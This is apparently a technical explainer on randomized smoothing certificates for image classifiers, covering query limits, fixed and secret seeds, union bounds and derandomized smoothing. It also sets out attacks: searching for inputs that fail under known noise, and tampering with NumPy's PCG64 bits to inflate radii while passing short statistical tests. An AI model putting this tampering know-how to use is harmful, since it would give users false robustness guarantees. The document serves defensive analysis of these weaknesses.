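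Storing the vote counts is safer. Each time an input comes back, the system adds the new votes to the old ones and answers only when a confidence sequence shows which class leads. The chance that it ever returns a wrong class for that input is then at most α, however often the attacker sends it, and every repetition makes the estimate more accurate. The counts for slightly altered copies still start from zero, so the system also needs a smaller α if many such copies are likely.

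Query limits reduce N. At the edge, 100 queries against PREDICT have about a 4 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong answer, compared with 35 per cent for 1,000. Lucas and colleagues include groups of attackers in their threat model, and ten people with 100 queries each have the same chance as one person with 1,000. The limit therefore has to cover the combined queries of everyone who might cooperate.

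Any such memory has to stay outside the base classifier. Voráček and Hein note that the certificate assumes f's output does not depend on earlier inputs and outputs. Their counterexample is a classifier that returns class 0 on its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. At 100,100 calls per certificate, CERTIFY would give its first nine inputs the maximum radius of 3.81σ for class 0, but soon afterwards the classifier would return class 1 for all nine. A defence that makes the network itself react to suspicious queries could also break the guarantee, whereas a limit or a store of votes outside the network leaves f unchanged.

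## Fixed seeds and faulty random number generators

A provider can defeat attackers who resend the same input by using the same noise for every query. The noise usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that calculates a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed always produces the same series. If the system resets the generator to the same seed before each query, it adds the same noise vectors to every input, and repeating a query gives the same answer.

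Lucas and colleagues argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible if attackers have full access to the model, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate. But CERTIFY's guarantee assumes that the input is chosen before the noise is drawn, and a fixed seed lets the attacker choose it afterwards.

### One seed and many inputs

With a good generator, a probability over the noise corresponds to a fraction of the seeds. The per-input guarantee then means that, for any given input, at most about 1 seed in 1,000 gives a false certificate. An all-inputs guarantee would mean that at most 1 seed in 1,000 gives a false certificate for one or more inputs.

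A guarantee that holds for each input separately does not imply that any one seed works for all inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 seeds and 1,000 inputs, and seed 1 fails only on input 1, seed 2 only on input 2, and so on. Each input has one bad seed, so the per-input guarantee holds at α = 0.001. But every seed still fails on some input, and an attacker who knows the seed can look for that input.

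Predictions have the same problem. Suppose a base classifier gives the wrong class at 10 per cent of all points, and these points are scattered so finely that any noisy copy has a 10 per cent chance of hitting one. The top-class probability is then 0.9 everywhere, and the smoothed classifier g is right on every input. The system, however, takes a plain majority vote over 10 fixed noise vectors. For a given input, at least 6 of the 10 copies are wrong with probability

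Σ (from k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00015

Someone who picks an input without knowing the noise will almost never see an error, but trying 100,000 inputs will turn up about 15 that get the wrong answer every time.

With 100 fixed vectors, the probability drops to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, so random search has almost no chance of finding a bad input. Such inputs still exist, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A real network's errors are not scattered at random, so an attacker could use gradients to look for inputs where the network gets many of the fixed copies wrong at once. The gradient attack by Lucas and colleagues gained nothing from fixed noise once there were more than a few copies, but a stronger attack might.

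### Enough noise for every image

A union bound can restore the guarantee because digital images are finite in number. Take one input, one class and n noise vectors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote share exceeds the true probability by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For N inputs, the chance that this happens anywhere is at most N · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives

n = ln(N/α) / (2t²)

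A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are N = 256³⁰⁷² possible images, and ln N ≈ 17,035. At α = 0.001 and a margin of t = 0.05, n is about 3.4 million vectors. With 100,000 vectors at the same α, the margin is 0.29.

| Inputs that the guarantee covers | Vectors for a margin of 0.05 | Margin with 100,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One input, chosen before the noise | 1,400 | 0.006 |
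| 10,000 inputs, chosen before the noise | 3,200 | 0.009 |
| One 32 by 32 image with every value changed by up to 8 levels | 1.7 million | 0.21 |
| All 32 by 32 colour images | 3.4 million | 0.29 |
| All 224 by 224 colour images | 167 million | above 1 |

If the system subtracts the margin from every vote share, then with probability 0.999 over the choice of noise, every lower bound is correct for every image. When the bounds are correct, even an attacker who knows all the noise vectors cannot find a false certificate. Covering ten classes as well as all the images adds only 2.3 to the logarithm.

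With 100,000 vectors and a margin of 0.29, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.55σ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter for unanimous votes and gives 1.01σ, compared with 3.81σ for a single input chosen in advance. Using 3.4 million vectors raises the maximum radius to 2.58σ, but would take about eight and a half minutes per image at the 15 seconds per 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, 100,000 vectors give no certificate.

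A base classifier with a clear majority on every input needs fewer vectors. In the search example, where the top class always has probability 0.9, about 33,400 fixed vectors are enough to ensure with probability 0.999 that no 32 by 32 image gets a wrong majority.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove a general result of this kind. They draw t sets of random numbers in advance, run a randomized classifier once with each, and take the majority vote. Their theorem sets t = (100/η²) · ln(|A|/δ), where |A| is the number of perturbed versions the attacker can choose from, δ is the permitted failure probability, and η is how far the original classifier's error must stay below one half. The number of draws grows only logarithmically with |A|, but the constant is 200 times larger than in the formula above, so η = 0.05 would require about 680 million draws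 to cover all 32 by 32 images. The theorem also limits only the share of examples an attacker can break, and doesn't guarantee that any particular example is safe.

For certificates, Ahmadi and colleagues run the certification procedure, CERTIFY, with each set of random numbers and take the median radius. The median can be false only if at least half of the runs return a false radius. If each run does so with probability at most 0.001, about 6,200 runs would cover every 32 by 32 image, but this takes more than 600 million noisy copies per image.

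### Models chosen after the noise

The union bound also requires the base classifier to be fixed before the noise is drawn. Otherwise, a developer could build a network that returns "cat" on the 100,000 fixed noisy copies of one image and "dog" everywhere else. CERTIFY would count 100,000 votes for "cat" and return a radius of 3.81σ, although g returns "dog" at every point.

Ordinary training would not produce anything so extreme, but it can fit a model to noise that repeats during training. Ahmadi and colleagues deliberately train on the fixed randomness in their experiment. They use random projection filters, a defence by Dong and Xu (2023) that replaces part of a network's first layer with random numbers. The original method draws new filters for each prediction, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues draw 11 sets, train a separate network for each, and combine the networks' predictions by vote.

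On CIFAR-10, the 11 networks with fixed filters were right on 63.0 per cent of images under a standard gradient attack, compared with 62.5 per cent for a majority vote over 30 predictions with fresh filters. Under AutoAttack, a collection of stronger attacks, the figures were 67.0 and 65.9 per cent. These gains may come from having 11 separately trained networks rather than from fixing the filters. Accuracy should be lower under stronger attacks, so the higher figures suggest AutoAttack did not work properly against either defence. The theorem does not cover the 11 networks, because they were trained on the fixed filters.

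Developers often compress a network after certifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and then have to certify the new version. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by reusing the noise from the first certification on the new version.

1. While certifying the original network, store the top class, its lower bound L, the seed of each noise vector, and the network's answer on each noisy copy.
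2. Regenerate some of the same noisy copies from the seeds, and run the compressed network on them.
3. Count how often the two networks disagree, and compute an upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement.
4. Return the radius σΦ⁻¹(L − ζ) for the compressed network.

If L is 0.90 and ζ is 0.01, the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. Each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 0.001, so by the union bound the certificate fails with probability at most 0.002, even if both steps use the same noise. Reusing the seeds makes the comparison about twice as fast, because the original network does not have to run again. In the best case, on CIFAR-10, the whole method took 0.71 hours for 500 images instead of 2.91.

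The seeds are stored separately for each input, so different inputs don't have to share noise. The risk comes from choosing the compressed network after seeing results on the stored noise. Ugare and colleagues propose their method for tools that try many compressed versions. If a developer tries 100 versions and keeps the one with the largest certified radius for an image, the permitted error rises from 0.002 to 0.101. If the list of versions was fixed in advance, the developer can bring the permitted error back to 0.002 by allowing each upper bound an error of 0.00001 instead of 0.001. With 10,000 copies and no disagreements, this raises ζ only from 0.0007 to 0.0012.

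Ugare and colleagues also expect developers to publish the stored seeds along with certified networks. Someone could then alter a network so that it agrees with the original only on the noisy copies those seeds generate. Anyone who doesn't trust the source of a compressed network should therefore estimate ζ with fresh noise.

### Shared noise in a test set

In Cohen and colleagues' pseudocode, CERTIFY and PREDICT call a function that draws new noise each time. Setting the seed once, at the start of a run, makes the run reproducible. Each image still gets separate noise, because the generator continues to new numbers.

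If the program resets the seed inside the function, all images get the same noise. The 100 copies used to guess the top class also reappear as the first 100 copies in the count, which can at most double the failure probability. A similar mistake can happen when several machines split a test set and all start from the same seed.

With shared noise, the expected number of false certificates among m images is still at most αm, but the errors can fall together in a few unlucky runs. Suppose 500 test images form 10 groups of 50, all 500 lie just below the threshold for certification, and within each group the votes depend on the noise in exactly the same way. With shared noise, a group gets either 50 false certificates or none. If the groups fail independently with probability 0.001 each, the expected total is

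10 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.5

which is the same as with separate noise. But at least one group fails with probability 0.01, and then at least 50 of the 500 certificates are false. With separate noise, there would be at most 4 false certificates with 99.9 per cent confidence.

Theorem 6, the lower bound on certified accuracy, assumes independent errors and therefore fails in this example. If one group gets false certificates, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 9 per cent even though the true certified accuracy is zero. This happens with a probability of 1 per cent, ten times the permitted 0.1 per cent. Without independence, the expected count guarantees only that the chance of k or more false certificates is at most αm/k. At α = 0.001, a statement with 99.9 per cent confidence would have to allow for all m certificates being false. The Bonferroni correction remains valid because it does not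 assume independence.

### Who knows the seed

A provider can choose noise in several ways:

| Design | Answer to a repeated query | How an attacker finds an error | Does the error last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public seed | the same | on their own computer, if they have the model | yes |
| One secret seed | the same | by querying, and learning about the noise from the answers | yes |
| Seed computed from the input and a secret key | the same | by querying different inputs | yes |
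| Fresh noise | can change | by querying the same or different inputs | no |
| Derandomized smoothing | the same | there are no sampling errors to find | – |

In the search example with 10 copies, 100,000 different inputs produce about 15 errors under any of the first four designs. The designs differ in how many queries the attacker needs to find these errors and whether the errors are likely to recur. With a public seed, the attacker can find all 15 without sending a query, so limits on queries don't help. With fresh noise, the attacker has to send all 100,000 queries, and an input that got a wrong answer will almost certainly get the right one next time.

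If the seed is secret, the attacker has to query the system, but each answer can reveal something about the noise. Each input the attacker tries can depend on all the earlier answers. With M yes-or-no answers, the attack can lead to fewer than 2^M different inputs across all possible series of answers, so a union bound over these inputs is enough. After 1,000 answers, a system with 100,000 noise vectors needs a margin of 0.06. If the system reports the exact vote count, each answer has 100,001 possible values and the margin rises to 0.24.

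With only 100 vectors, as in a typical prediction, this bound becomes useless after 62 yes-or-no answers. The proof then no longer rules out a successful attack, although an attack may still fail. If the seed leaks, the attacker can search without queries.

The third design avoids most of this leakage. The provider computes the seed by applying a cryptographic function to the input and a secret key. An attacker who lacks the key and cannot break the cryptography cannot distinguish these seeds from independent random ones, so answers for one input reveal nothing about the noise for another. The error limits for fresh noise then apply to each new input, and repeating an input gives no new chance of an error. The provider also has to round the input to the network's precision before computing the seed. Otherwise, an attacker could get new noise by changing a decimal that has no effect on the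 image.

With a keyed seed, as with a cache, an error persists when the same input is submitted again. A keyed seed is therefore better suited to a spam filter, where the attacker needs only one mistake, than to a system where lasting errors are the main danger. Deriving the seed from the input without a secret key does not give the same protection, because the attacker can compute every seed.

### Smoothing without a failure probability

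Derandomized smoothing removes the sampling error by checking every possible noise value. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, do this for perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Their noise does not add a random number to each value. Instead, it picks a random split point between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If λ is at least one half, each value changes as follows:

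- if the split point is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the value moves to the middle of its part;
- if the split point is 1 or above, the value becomes 0.5, which carries no information about the original.

A perturbation that changes one value by δᵢ affects the noisy copy only if the split point falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the whole noisy copy changes with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Each class's probability therefore changes by at most this much, so the lead of the top class over the runner-up shrinks by at most ‖δ‖₁/λ. With exact probabilities p_A and p_B for the two classes, the certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B).

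Because the argument uses a union bound, the split points for different pixels don't have to be independent. Levine and Feizi choose one random split point and obtain the others by adding a fixed offset for each pixel, wrapping around at 2λ. With 8-bit images, only about 2λ × 255 split points give different results, so the system runs the network on all of them and computes each class's exact share of the predictions. At the highest noise level they tested, λ is about 6.06, so this takes around 3,090 runs instead of the usual 100,000 samples.

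A pseudo-random generator produces the offsets when the classifier is trained, and the seed is stored with the classifier and can be public. The proof holds for every set of offsets, so an attacker has no unlucky seeds to exploit, and the developer can train the network on those offsets.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified 36 per cent of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 27 per cent for additive uniform noise with α = 0.001. At the highest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44. Part of the accuracy gain comes from noise that leaves images easier for the network to classify, not from removing the sampling error.

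The same trick does not work for additive noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels, in which f returns 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. If both pixels receive the same uniform noise, their difference never changes, so f returns 1 on every noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) and 0 on every noisy copy of (0.6, 0.4). The ℓ1 distance between the two points is 0.4, and with independent noise of the same range, the probability that f returns 1 could differ between them by at most 0.4.

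The certified radius is also smaller in the ℓ2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ1 radius of 4 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 4/√3,072, or about 0.07. Levine and Feizi leave other norms as an open question and note that a deterministic ℓ2 method by Kao and colleagues (2020) is unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### A generator with altered bits

All the sampling designs assume that the generator produces the intended noise. Dahiya and colleagues consider an attacker who can change the generator. Such tampering has happened in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a standard generator that a widely used security library adopted.

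Their experiments use 500 CIFAR-10 test images, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, with 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the class and 10,000 to count votes. They first replace the Gaussian noise with other distributions. Uniform noise inflates many radii, but it also makes the classifier misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly, so a user would notice the change.

A less visible attack changes PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy turns each into a normally distributed number with the Ziggurat method, which cuts the bell curve into layers. Eight bits choose the layer, one bit sets the sign, and the remaining 55 bits set the position within the layer. Dahiya and colleagues alter each group of bits in turn:

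- changing sign bits makes some or all negative numbers positive;
- shifting the layer bits moves some or all numbers closer to zero;
- changing the position bits moves numbers away from zero.

The table gives the strongest and weakest versions of the first two attacks, and the strongest version of the third. The ratios compare radii from the altered generator with radii from the original, using only images that received the same class with both.

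| Altered bits | Radii at least 1.5 times too large | Largest ratio | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 | Normality test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 991 | 0.20 |
| Sign, strongest | 28% | 81 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Sign, weakest | 9% | 18 | 299 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Layer, strongest | 26% | 41 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Layer, weakest | 7% | 6 | 309 | 0.045 |
| Position, strongest | 4% | 2.1 | 0 | – |

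The factor of 81 in the paper's abstract comes from one image whose original radius was at most 0.01, since no radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25. Ratios are unstable for radii this small, even without an attack. If the lower bound L is 0.505 in one run and 0.510 in the next, a difference of one standard error, the radius doubles. The share of images with much larger radii is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect than the largest ratio.

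The sign attack may inflate radii partly because it makes the noisy copies more alike. If every random number is positive, the noise brightens the whole image, and the noise's spread around its new average is 60 per cent of σ. The base classifier then receives less varied inputs and gives the same answer more often.

An inflated radius is not necessarily false. Dahiya and colleagues do not measure how often attacks succeed within one, but infer the danger from the success rates Cohen and colleagues reported for attacks beyond the certified radius.

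### How easily tests detect it

Dahiya and colleagues tested the generators with 15 tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran each test on 1,000 streams of a million bits, and a good generator should pass each test at least 980 times. Every altered generator clearly failed some of the tests, including the frequency test, which checks whether ones and zeros are equally common. The claim that the attack escapes NIST's tests applies to shorter streams. NIST allows as few as 100 bits for the frequency test, and the pass rates for the weakest sign and layer attacks dropped substantially only above 100,000 bits.

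MT19937, Python's default generator, failed the frequency test on all 1,000 streams, which is surprising because its bits are well balanced. The test program may have caused the failure by writing each 32-bit output as a 64-bit number and filling the other half with zeros.

The normality test was a Shapiro–Wilk test on 5,000 numbers. The weakest layer attack passed at the 0.01 threshold, and the other tested versions failed. But two noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image use more than 5,000 numbers, and certifying one image with 10,000 copies uses about 31 million. A test on more of this noise would be much more sensitive. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using about 100,000 numbers and several different tests, since no single test detected every attack reliably. Even these tests would miss a generator that produces good numbers during testing and altered ones during certification.

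### Why α does not cover a faulty generator

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the probability of the top class under whatever noise the system draws. The radius formula requires that probability under independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the generator produces different noise, the bound can be correct for that noise but wrong for the Gaussian noise the formula requires. Rounding errors in the arithmetic can also violate the Gaussian assumption, even without an attacker.

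Suppose the top class has probability 0.6 under Gaussian noise and 0.9 under the altered noise. The correct formula gives a radius of 0.25σ, but CERTIFY with 100,000 copies will return about 1.26σ in almost every run. If f is the worst case, nearly all of these certificates are false, rather than 1 in 1,000. Lowering α to 10⁻⁹ reduces the returned radius only to 1.25σ, and taking more copies increases the radius slightly.

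An attacker can also alter the noise to make radii smaller, so that the user wastes computing time or gets no certificate. α does not limit this either, but a radius that is too small is still correct.

Publishing the seed helps auditors detect tampering, because a clean copy of the software will produce different noise from the same seed than the altered generator did. A provider can also combine the bits of two generators from separate sources, setting each output bit to 1 if exactly one of the two input bits is 1. If the sources are independent and at least one is good, the combined bits are good too. The code that turns these bits into Gaussian noise still has to be correct.
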